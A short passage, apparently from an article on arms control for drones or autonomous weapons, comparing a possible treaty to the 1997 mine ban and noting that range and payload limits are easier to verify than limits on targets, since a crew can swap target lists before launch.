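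Supporters could then negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as happened with the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. The United States and Russia never joined that treaty, and they could stay out of this one too. Inspectors could measure a drone's range, battery life and payload, but limits on where it operates and what it attacks would be much harder to check, because a crew can load a different map or target list minutes before launch.
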